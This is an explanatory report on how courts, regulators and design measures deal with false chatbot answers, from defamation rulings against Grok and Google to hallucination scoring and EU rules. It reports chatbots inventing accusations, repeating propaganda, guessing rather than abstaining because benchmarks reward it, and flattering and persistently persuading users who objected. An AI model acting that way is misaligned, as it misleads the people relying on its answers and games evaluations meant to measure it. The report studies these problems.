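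A tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misstated a policy to a customer. A company is liable for this if it owed the customer a duty of care, carelessly gave inaccurate information, and caused a loss because the customer reasonably relied on it. Air Canada suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The correct policy was on another page, but a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. The airline had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

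The decision puts responsibility on the company that deploys the chatbot, regardless of who built the model. But it comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It would also be harder to bring such a claim against OpenAI over a wrong answer about an airline's fares, because ChatGPT's users are not asking OpenAI about its own policies.

### German courts and the company's own words

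German courts have been quicker to hold AI companies responsible, partly because the claimants asked for an order to stop rather than damages. Such an order does not require fault, so the courts did not have to ask what any employee knew.

LG Hamburg (2025), an interim order from the city's regional court, concerned a post by Grok on X. In August 2025, Grok listed the campaign group Campact among organizations heavily dependent on state funding and said that a large share of its money came from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any government money, directly or indirectly. Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to show that it was true, but offered no evidence. The court held that AI authorship made no difference, because xAI ran the account and had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it there. xAI risks a fine of up to €250,000 if it repeats the claim.

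LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May from the regional court in Munich, gives fuller reasons. When someone typed a publisher's name into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices. It had mixed in information about unrelated companies, which none of the linked pages connected with the publisher. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google directed them to an online form, and eight days later the overview was still much the same.

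Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court disagreed, because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that were in none of its sources. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. It could also have compared the text with the linked pages without contacting their owners. The court added that if Google were not responsible, the publisher might have no remedy, since the owners of those pages had never made the accusation. The ruling is in effect a legal answer to the responsibility gap, because it assigns a statement that nobody intended to the company that chose to run the system.

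The court did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because in this case the publisher had complained. Google says that the case is about "specific and narrow errors" and that it will appeal (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling*, 2026).

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court decided a trademark case in Google's favour. The AI Overviews had named cheaper imitations of a company's perfumes, but had stayed close to the linked search results. In *KI Flash* (2026), the law firm SKW Schwarz considers the two decisions compatible because a court is more likely to treat text as the AI provider's own the further it departs from its sources. If defamation courts adopt this distinction, a provider could face less legal risk when its chatbot faithfully repeats propaganda than when it invents an accusation.

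### How much a disclaimer counts

Companies commonly warn users that chatbots make mistakes. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who admits a story may be untrue and tells it anyway. Volokh likewise argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know the risk of error is considerable.

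The Georgia court accepted the disclaimers, but only after examining evidence of what the journalist had seen and believed. Starbuck's case had not reached that stage, so Adams refused to assume that everyone who read about him had seen a warning. In Keene's case, the judge treated the presence of any disclaimer as a disputed fact. These rulings are consistent because the judges had different amounts of evidence.

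The Munich court was less sympathetic. It found nothing in the overview to suggest it might be unreliable, and held that the chance to check the links did not excuse Google, just as an accurate article inside a newspaper does not excuse a false headline on the front page. It added that the overview would lose much of its purpose if users had to check every link. In the Hamburg case, Grok had the opposite of a disclaimer. It described its statements as based on facts, so the court expected users to give them particular weight.

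The German reasoning fits ordinary use better, because the British survey of chatbot users suggests that a general warning leaves many people confident in the answers. A disclaimer should matter when it made a particular reader doubtful, but it is a poor excuse for a company that also presents its product as a reliable source of answers.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230, part of an American law from 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie on X, for instance, the person it harms can generally sue the user but not X. The law does not protect a service that helped create the information.

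Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for text its own model generates. Google did not invoke Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss Starbuck's case, and it assumed, for that request only, that an AI's output can be defamatory. Google's decision not to raise the defence does not settle whether it would have worked.

The argument against protection is strongest when the model invents the accusation, as it allegedly did with Wolf River, because no other source provided it. If a chatbot quotes a false article word for word, the company has a better case that someone else provided the information. Most answers fall between these extremes, since chatbots usually paraphrase and combine several sources. As in Germany, the law may therefore be more lenient towards repeated propaganda than towards invented claims.

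### Falsehoods that name nobody

Defamation law covers only falsehoods that damage someone's reputation. According to Adams, the statement must also refer to the person who is suing. Wolf River can meet that requirement, and perhaps the Moldovan speaker could too. But if a chatbot says that Ukraine bombed the monastery that Russia shelled, or that a vaccine hardly works, it usually damages nobody's reputation, so nobody can sue for defamation.

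This limit is justified because a general power to punish falsehoods would require courts to decide what is true about wars and medicines, which is the power free-speech advocates fear. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, because false statements do not lose constitutional protection merely by being false.

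Somebody who becomes ill after following a chatbot's false medical advice could try suing for negligence. American courts have been reluctant to allow such suits against publishers. In a 1991 case, two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms lost their suit against its publisher, because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. An AI company is in a weaker position than that publisher, since its own model writes the text, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the answer caused the illness.

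Private lawsuits therefore do the least about falsehoods that mislead the public about politics, war and health, which are the ones critics worry about most. Regulators can act on some of these cases, and Wachter and colleagues have proposed a legal duty to tell the truth that would cover more of them.

### Weak safeguards as "a feature"

On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, now the parent company of X and of Musk's AI business, over sexualized images that Grok had made of real people, including teenagers. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the company removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to promote a product that was behind its rivals. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," he wrote (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*).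 Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. The company replied that such material is abhorrent and that people who try to create it should be prosecuted, which places the responsibility on users.

If the allegation is true, it would be hard to argue that there is a responsibility gap, because the company had control, could foresee the result and expected to benefit. The allegation is also much more serious than the one against Google in the Wolf River case, where Google may only have failed to prevent an error.

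Parts of the theory could apply to falsehoods. A state that sues under consumer protection law does not need a plaintiff with a damaged reputation, so it could bring a case over false answers about vaccines. Jones also accuses the companies of falsely telling consumers they were protected. A company that advertised accuracy checks it had switched off could face the same accusation.

It would be harder to show that a company had removed a standard safeguard against falsehoods. GPT-5.2 tended not to promote conspiracy theories, which suggests that a stronger constraint was available, but its rivals promoted them when asked, which suggests that the constraint was not standard in the industry. Software can also recognize nudity far more reliably than it can recognize false statements, so a company has a better excuse for missing a falsehood.

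Sexual images of children are illegal whether or not a chatbot makes them, but most false statements about politics or medicine are lawful in the United States. A company would argue that the First Amendment protects them. Companies also don't usually advertise inaccuracy. Musk promised a "maximum truth-seeking" chatbot, but if a state challenged that promise, the company could reply that it was a slogan and not a guarantee. The state would have a stronger case if internal documents showed that the company had removed an effective accuracy check because it was making the chatbot less popular.

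## Design measures that reduce false answers

A lawsuit of that kind would depend on how well the accuracy check worked and how much it cost the company. Companies can reduce false answers at several stages, from scoring a model during development to correcting an answer after someone has read it. Most of these measures have a drawback, usually that the chatbot answers fewer questions or takes more computing to run.

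### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper explains separately why models start guessing and why later training doesn't stop the guessing.

Guessing starts in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with classifying a given statement as valid or not, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. Any model that writes can also be used to classify statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability and as an error otherwise. A model that almost never wrote falsehoods would therefore classify statements accurately, so on subjects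 where accurate classification is impossible, the model has to write falsehoods.

To make this precise, they imagine testing the judge on a mixture. Half the statements come from the training text, which they assume is entirely true, and half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that:

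error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the accepted statements occur in the training text and how often the model writes them. It is normally small after the first stage of training, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling its probabilities up or down.

The proof follows from the judge's two possible mistakes. If the judge accepts an error, the model must give that error a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects true statements from the training text, the model must write low-probability statements about as often as they occur in that text. When errors vastly outnumber truths in this range, most of the low-probability statements it writes are errors. The factor of 2 appears because each type of mistake affects only half the test.

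Suppose somebody's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model always answers with a date. The best it can do is to give each of the 365 dates an equal probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This is almost the same as the actual error rate of a model that picks a date at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

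For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues also show how to estimate a model's minimum error rate from its training text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in the text so often. The method builds on an idea from Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

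A better model cannot work out a birthday that nobody wrote down, but it can fix some errors that have different causes. The same DeepSeek model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a later model that worked through the word letter by letter got it right.

The theory explains falsehoods that a model invents, such as John Major's fall into a pond, better than it explains propaganda that a model repeats. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines truth only as what the source documents might contain. By that definition, a model that repeats a hoax from its training text is not hallucinating. The 2025 version assumes the training text is true, with more errors expected when it isn't.

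### Scoring that makes guessing costly

Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished chatbot. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that a model can abstain when it is uncertain, although no model will ever answer every question correctly because some questions have no answer that anyone can find. Post-training could teach models to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues blame false answers on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.6 points on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance earns more than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. The tenth could give some credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer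 containing hallucinations.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question and to deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain. The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's confidence is above t:

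| Model's confidence | Plain scoring | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Earlier versions of the SAT, the American university entrance test, penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold written into the instructions, so that a single model can answer more or less readily as the question requires. They also want it in the main benchmarks, because a model can do badly on a separate hallucination test and still lead the rankings that matter to developers.

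The argument proves that plain scoring rewards guessing, but not that benchmarks are the main reason chatbots guess. *Nature* published a later version in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of its four authors were at OpenAI when they wrote the original, and their account spreads the blame across the whole field. But public benchmarks don't prevent a company from penalizing wrong answers in its own training. A company that doesn't penalize them is missing a constraint in the sense critics mean.

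Threshold scoring also needs a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. A model that assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right half the time will still state falsehoods at a threshold of 0.75. Kalai and colleagues note that a model's confidence tends to be realistic after the first stage of training, and that post-training can make it less so.

### How much current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" shows how often a model that doesn't give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals.

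Leading models differ widely in how often they guess instead of abstaining when they lack an answer. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Companies can therefore constrain their models to abstain, and some do so much more than others.

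The rate says nothing about how often a model is right, however, so it doesn't tell a user how many wrong answers to expect. That number can be worked out, because Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Figures marked "about" in this table come from that calculation:

| Model | Guessing rate | Right answers | Wrong answers |
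|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | under 79% | over 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

Fable 5.2 guesses more readily than Opus 5.5 when it doesn't know the answer, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it knows more. A company can therefore reduce falsehoods by making a model either more knowledgeable or more cautious. Google's two models have by far the lowest share of wrong answers, though Argon answers correctly less than half the time.

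The choice between Opus and Argon depends on how much a wrong answer matters. Under plain scoring, Opus leads by about 65 to 48. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, they are almost level, with Opus at 48 and Argon at 46. With a penalty of 3, Argon would lead by about 42 to 13. This last comparison is rough, because the testers did not tell the models about a penalty of 3, and Opus might have abstained more often if they had.

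These figures don't measure how often the models are wrong in ordinary use. The questions are deliberately difficult, and Artificial Analysis dropped the ones that had become too easy. They test what a model can recall, not how it performs with a web search or responds to a leading question or propaganda. The rates also vary with the model's settings. Carbon's is 11% when it reasons at length but 4% at a medium setting.

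It is unclear how many right answers a company has to give up to reduce guessing. On an older version of the test, Argon's accuracy was 5 percentage points lower than that of Google's previous large model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut its rate from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. If a model can tell when its guesses are close to random, it loses very few right answers by abstaining.

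### Choosing and checking sources

Retrieval can supply facts that a model never learned. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucinations, but they point out that plain scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful. Retrieval also adds steps that can fail. The system turns the question into a search, ranks the results and passes text from some of them to the model, which writes an answer with citations.

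Ranking has to account for a page's age as well as its source's reputation. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the EBU and BBC audit, describes how Copilot used a 2023 article by the Canadian broadcaster CBC to answer a question about NATO. Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not joined, although Sweden had become a member in 2024. CBC was a reliable source and Copilot reported it accurately, but the article was out of date. For questions about current facts, a company could make the system rank recent pages higher or look for a newer page that contradicts the one it found.

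A chatbot can also assess the source of a claim. Huo reports that when the NPR and NewsGuard researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. This is more useful than blocking the sites, because the user learns why the number is doubtful.

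A short list of approved sources would be safer in some ways, but it would exclude useful pages along with bad ones. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that for some conspiracy theories, a chatbot had found and summarized the only existing debunking, which was in Turkish. A system restricted to major English-language outlets would have missed it.

Comparing a chatbot's answer with the page it cites can catch errors that a check on the page's reputation would miss. When ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was still Pope, the page it cited had the correct information.

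Checking citations involves several tests of increasing difficulty:

- **Does the page exist?** ChatGPT once linked to a Wikipedia article on the European Union's "Enlargement Goals for 2040". There was no such article and no official policy of that name. Software can detect a dead link almost instantly.
- **Does the page contain the claim?** The system has to split the answer into separate claims and compare each one with the cited text, as Xu and colleagues did with an AI model.
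- **Does the claim follow from what the page says?** A Georgian broadcaster's site had nothing about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A system needs to treat silence as silence.

Google could run the second check before it displays a summary. It should then delete the claims that the cited pages contradict and search for better sources for the other unsupported claims. Deleting every unsupported claim would remove many true statements, since the cited pages contradicted only about a quarter of the unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found. The extra comparisons would take time and computing power, and a summary that faithfully repeated a hoax would still pass.

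### Questions with false premises

A well-checked answer can still mislead if the chatbot accepts a false assumption in the question. The toolkit groups this problem with excessive sensitivity to wording. One remedy is to have the system restate the question neutrally before it searches, so that "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" becomes "Who bombed the monastery?" It can then answer the original question if the assumption is true, or correct the assumption if it is false.

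In NewsGuard's audit, Le Chat gave six false answers to ten leading questions in English, but only one when the wording was neutral. Restating leading questions neutrally could therefore cut the six to one at best, since a model may restate a question badly or still be influenced by the original wording. The model also needs a good source to answer the neutral question, so this measure would do little in a data void.

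A chatbot trained to challenge false premises may also start disputing true ones. For example, if someone asks why a bridge collapsed, it might question whether the bridge collapsed at all. NPR asked only about false narratives, so its test could not detect this fault. A company training a chatbot this way would also need to test it on questions with true premises and count how often it objected.

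### Written rules of behaviour

Companies also write rules for how their chatbots should behave, then train and test models against them. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support, according to Huo. Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or a source has a particular viewpoint.

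OpenAI's rule is sensible for a question about vaccines. It would have helped less on the night of the Bondi Beach attack, when there was no scientific evidence about a bystander's name and the only clue to the hoax was that the website was unreliable. Rules for breaking news would have to be more specific. For example, they might require two independent reports before a chatbot names anyone, even though this would sometimes make it slower than its rivals.

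Written rules cost little, and outsiders can check a chatbot's answers against them, but their effect is harder to measure than that of a scoring system or a link check. ChatGPT's answers in NPR's test reflected its training, web search and rules together, so the test can't show how much the rules contributed. The experiment in which a truth constraint cut GPT-4o's false claims suggests that even a short instruction can have a large effect, but models told to disregard an unreliable source have often used it anyway. A company could measure a rule's effect by asking a model the same questions with and without the rule, then publish the difference, including any increase in refusals.

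A rule about "reliable sources" also leaves the company to decide which sources are reliable, so free-speech advocates would want the criteria published. Rules that apply to every subject, such as stating a source's date or the strength of the evidence, are easier to defend.

### Correcting errors after the fact

Even a careful company will miss some errors. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested which source should correct them. In the study, 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with "Drew", a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and said its favourite cuisine was Italian. Drew then stated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew itself, from an expert chatbot called "Dr. Kerry" or from a web page.

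Sen and Lee report that all three corrections reduced belief in the myth equally well. But participants' opinions of Drew differed:

| Who corrected the error | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Participants who felt closer to Drew also changed their minds more, but only when Drew made the correction. Some took the correction as a sign of honesty, and one said it had reinforced their trust in Drew.

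A company that fears for its reputation therefore has less reason to hide its chatbot's mistakes. Still, the study had only 40 people in each group, and its main statistical tests appear to cover only about 102 of the 120 participants, so it could have missed modest differences in how well the corrections worked. Drew made a mistake in every group, and participants rated its trustworthiness only at the end. The experiment thus shows that self-correction left Drew more trusted than the alternatives did, but not that it prevented any loss of trust.

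More importantly, the researchers scripted both the error and the correction, so Drew did not have to detect its own error, which is the difficult part for a real chatbot. Greater trust would also be undeserved if the next answer were just as unreliable.

Users can sometimes prompt a correction themselves. Caulfield recommends asking a chatbot to re-examine the evidence and sources and then summarize them, and says the second answer is usually better. This is one expert's experience, not a measured effect, and the method helps only people who think to ask. The wording may matter, because the chatbot flattered consultants in the Harvard study who objected to answers they thought were wrong, and kept trying to persuade them.

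Companies already correct some errors that outsiders report. Google told NPR that it had updated some of the answers in the test, and the search engine DuckDuckGo says that it asks users to flag bad answers and fixes them continuously. These fixes don't help people who have already read the mistake unless the company tells them. A chatbot company that keeps its users' conversations could find those who received a particular false answer and show them a correction the next time they opened the app. That would be practical for a wrong voting deadline, where the error is clear and the harm still avoidable. Sending corrections for millions of minor mistakes would be a nuisance, and people could also object to the company searching private conversations.

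### Refusals, caveats and the pressure to answer

A chatbot that abstains when it is unsure gives fewer false answers, but it also withholds some right ones. If it is 60% sure of each of its answers to ten questions and abstains from all of them, it avoids about four wrong answers and loses about six right ones. This may be worthwhile for questions about mixing medicines, but not for ones about the cast of an old film. The toolkit counts refusing legitimate news questions as a failure in itself, and people who get no answer may turn to a worse source.

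A chatbot can often give a useful answer without guessing. Kalai and colleagues suggest "Sometime in autumn" in place of an exact date, and mention asking the user a question or leaving out doubtful details. A chatbot that lacks a reliable voter registration deadline could link to the election office. A company needs to count both refusals and false answers, because counting only one would miss half of a change like the one NewsGuard recorded between 2024 and 2025.

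Caveats let a chatbot answer while admitting doubt, but readers may never reach one that comes as late as Meta AI's did in its answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France. Putting serious doubt in the first sentence, before the claim, would fix this. Adding caveats to every claim would be no better, because readers would learn to skip them. Under the toolkit, chatbots should convey as much certainty as the evidence warrants, which would mean stating well-established facts plainly.

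The remaining obstacle is commercial, because a chatbot that says "I don't know" may look less capable to users and in rankings than one that guesses. Artificial Analysis has taken a step towards the remedy that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Its main index, which combines nine tests, now gives a 5% weight to avoiding hallucination and a 10% weight to accuracy on the same questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026, index announcement).

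OpenAI's latest model illustrates how weak that incentive is. The company's researchers had explained how tests reward guessing, yet the guessing rate rose from 50% in GPT-6 Astra to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra. The overall score rose by five points, and if the index simply subtracts the guessing rate from 100, the extra guessing reduced that gain by less than half a point. This doesn't show that OpenAI accepted more guessing to climb the rankings, and a more knowledgeable model can guess more often and still be wrong less often.

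## What the law already requires

The law could give companies a stronger reason than rankings and users do to stop their chatbots guessing, but so far it mostly doesn't. Neither the European Union nor the United States sets a general standard of accuracy for chatbots' answers. European law mainly requires companies to disclose that they are using AI and to manage the risks, while American law protects much false speech. China requires companies to work on accuracy, but the same rules require them to uphold the state's values.

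### Labels under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on AI. It takes effect in stages. In July 2026, days before many of the rules were due to apply, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed some of the dates.

The Act requires accuracy only from "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The July amendments postponed that requirement to 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot for general use is not normally high-risk, so its makers won't have to meet the requirement even after those dates.

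The rules that do apply to ordinary chatbots concern disclosure and have been in force since 2 August 2026. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, a chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The maker must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that its system generates. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. An organization that uses AI must label any deepfakes it makes with it, and any AI-written text it publishes to inform people about matters of public interest.

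None of these duties depends on whether the content is true, although the European Commission presents them as a response to risks that include misinformation. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question already knows that an AI is answering, and a propagandist who publishes fake articles is unlikely to label them.

An exemption may be the most useful part for accuracy. AI-written text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the reviewer must examine the substance, not just correct the spelling. This gives publishers that want to avoid the label a reason to have the facts checked. Answers in a chat window get no such review, so the exemption does not make them more accurate.

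The Act also has little effect on people who pass on falsehoods. It excludes personal, non-professional use, even when a private person makes a deepfake and posts it. The law firm William Fry notes that people who only distribute others' AI content do not count as AI users under the Act, although the Commission encourages them to leave any marks in place. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission has not identified any single marking technique that meets the Act's standard, so companies have to combine several. The marks are also lost when someone rewrites an answer in their own words.

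National authorities enforce most of these rules, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises any chatbot whose maker also developed the underlying model, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The authorities' enforcement powers began only in August, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), so there has been little time to see how they will use them.

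### Manipulation and systemic risk

Two other parts of the AI Act relate more closely to the charge against the companies. One is a ban on manipulation, which has been in force since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann (2025) reports in *Prohibited AI practices*. It covers AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour, as quoted by the law blog Inside Privacy. The Commission's non-binding guidelines say that deceptive techniques involve presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a friend or relative.

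The ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company that set up a chatbot to talk people out of cancer treatment with invented studies could meet all of these conditions, while a chatbot that gets a date wrong fails most of them. A case like the experiment in which GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories falls in between. GPT-4o changed what people believed, but a false belief on its own is not a distorted decision, and harm would be difficult to prove.

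The other part covers general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable ones have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk as large-scale harm arising from a model's advanced capabilities, and its preamble mentions the spread of false content as one example. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

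In practice the duty is narrower than the preamble suggests. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion or deception, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A developer could reasonably test for this by repeating the conspiracy experiment on its own model. But the code does not require developers to measure how often a model makes up facts, such as a person's birthday.

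The July amendments added a stricter rule. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. A company can break this ban without intending its system to make such images, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent them. The European Union's text mentions refusal training, filters and guardrails among the possible measures, which are judged against the state of the art.

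This is a law against releasing a chatbot without a particular ethical constraint. The EU has no equivalent for falsehoods, and writing one would be much harder. Every chatbot on sale will foreseeably give some false answers, and the authorities would need to agree on what was false before they could find that a safeguard had failed.

### Assessing a risk before releasing a feature

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Article 34 requires the companies that run these services to assess their systemic risks, including risks to elections, public health and public security. They must do this every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce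 the risks they find. Independent auditors check whether each company has met its duties, but they don't grade individual answers.

The DSA sets no permitted error rate. If a chatbot gave many people the wrong voting deadline, its maker would have to treat that as a risk to elections and take reasonable steps to reduce it, but the DSA would probably not require anything if the chatbot often got the casts of films wrong. The law also gives companies considerable freedom in how they describe their own risks, which is the main issue in the Grok case.

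On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), X had to send the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's features before deploying them. The Commission also widened an investigation, begun in December 2023, into the systems that choose which posts X's users see. It can impose measures on X while it investigates, or accept binding promises from the company to fix the problem, according to *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026).

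Sexual images prompted the investigation. The announcement mentions illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to physical and mental well-being, but not false information. A decision against X would therefore not directly cover answers like the ones naming Edward Crabtree as the hero of Bondi Beach. It could still affect them, because it would establish that a platform has to assess a chatbot before adding it.

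There had been no decision by early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that X had by then published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. Vergnolle, who has studied the legal and technical links between the two services, argues that X had to include Grok, whether as part of X or as a "related system". X had also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk in its reports, but at least 23,000 such images later appeared on the platform.

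This is strong evidence of a missing constraint on the company, rather than on the chatbot itself. xAI could have trained Grok to refuse these requests, but a risk assessment would have required X to write down what Grok might do before millions of people could use it. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the DSA in this case, which involves indisputably illegal sexual images of children, it will struggle with disinformation, because much of that content is lawful and people disagree about what is false.

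The Commission has already fined X once under the DSA, but for other reasons. The €120 million penalty, imposed in December 2025, was the first under the law. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that regulators objected, among other things, to X's blue checkmarks, which they considered deceptive. X and Musk are asking an EU court to annul the decision. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) announced that the American government applied in September 2026 to support them. The investigation behind the fine took two years, and at the same pace a decision on Grok would come in early 2028.

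### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to users' questions, including by searching the web. Before the designation, a Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, as Grok is.

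OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties that come with ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists risks OpenAI must assess, including harm to elections, public security and users' well-being. Search Engine Journal points out that designation is not a finding of wrongdoing. Breaking the rules after designation can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

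It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many answers involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which would bring it into the risk assessment. Vergnolle makes a similar argument about Grok, so the Commission's decision on X may help settle the question. If the argument fails, the rules could cover answers ChatGPT finds online but not those it invents without searching, even though models are more likely to guess when they have no source.

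The designation should also make ChatGPT easier to study. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to investigate systemic risks and judge whether the company's remedies work. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to examine whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Researchers could ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT answers election questions, or which sources it cites most. The data might provide some of the evidence on ordinary use that audits lack, depending on what OpenAI has to hand over.

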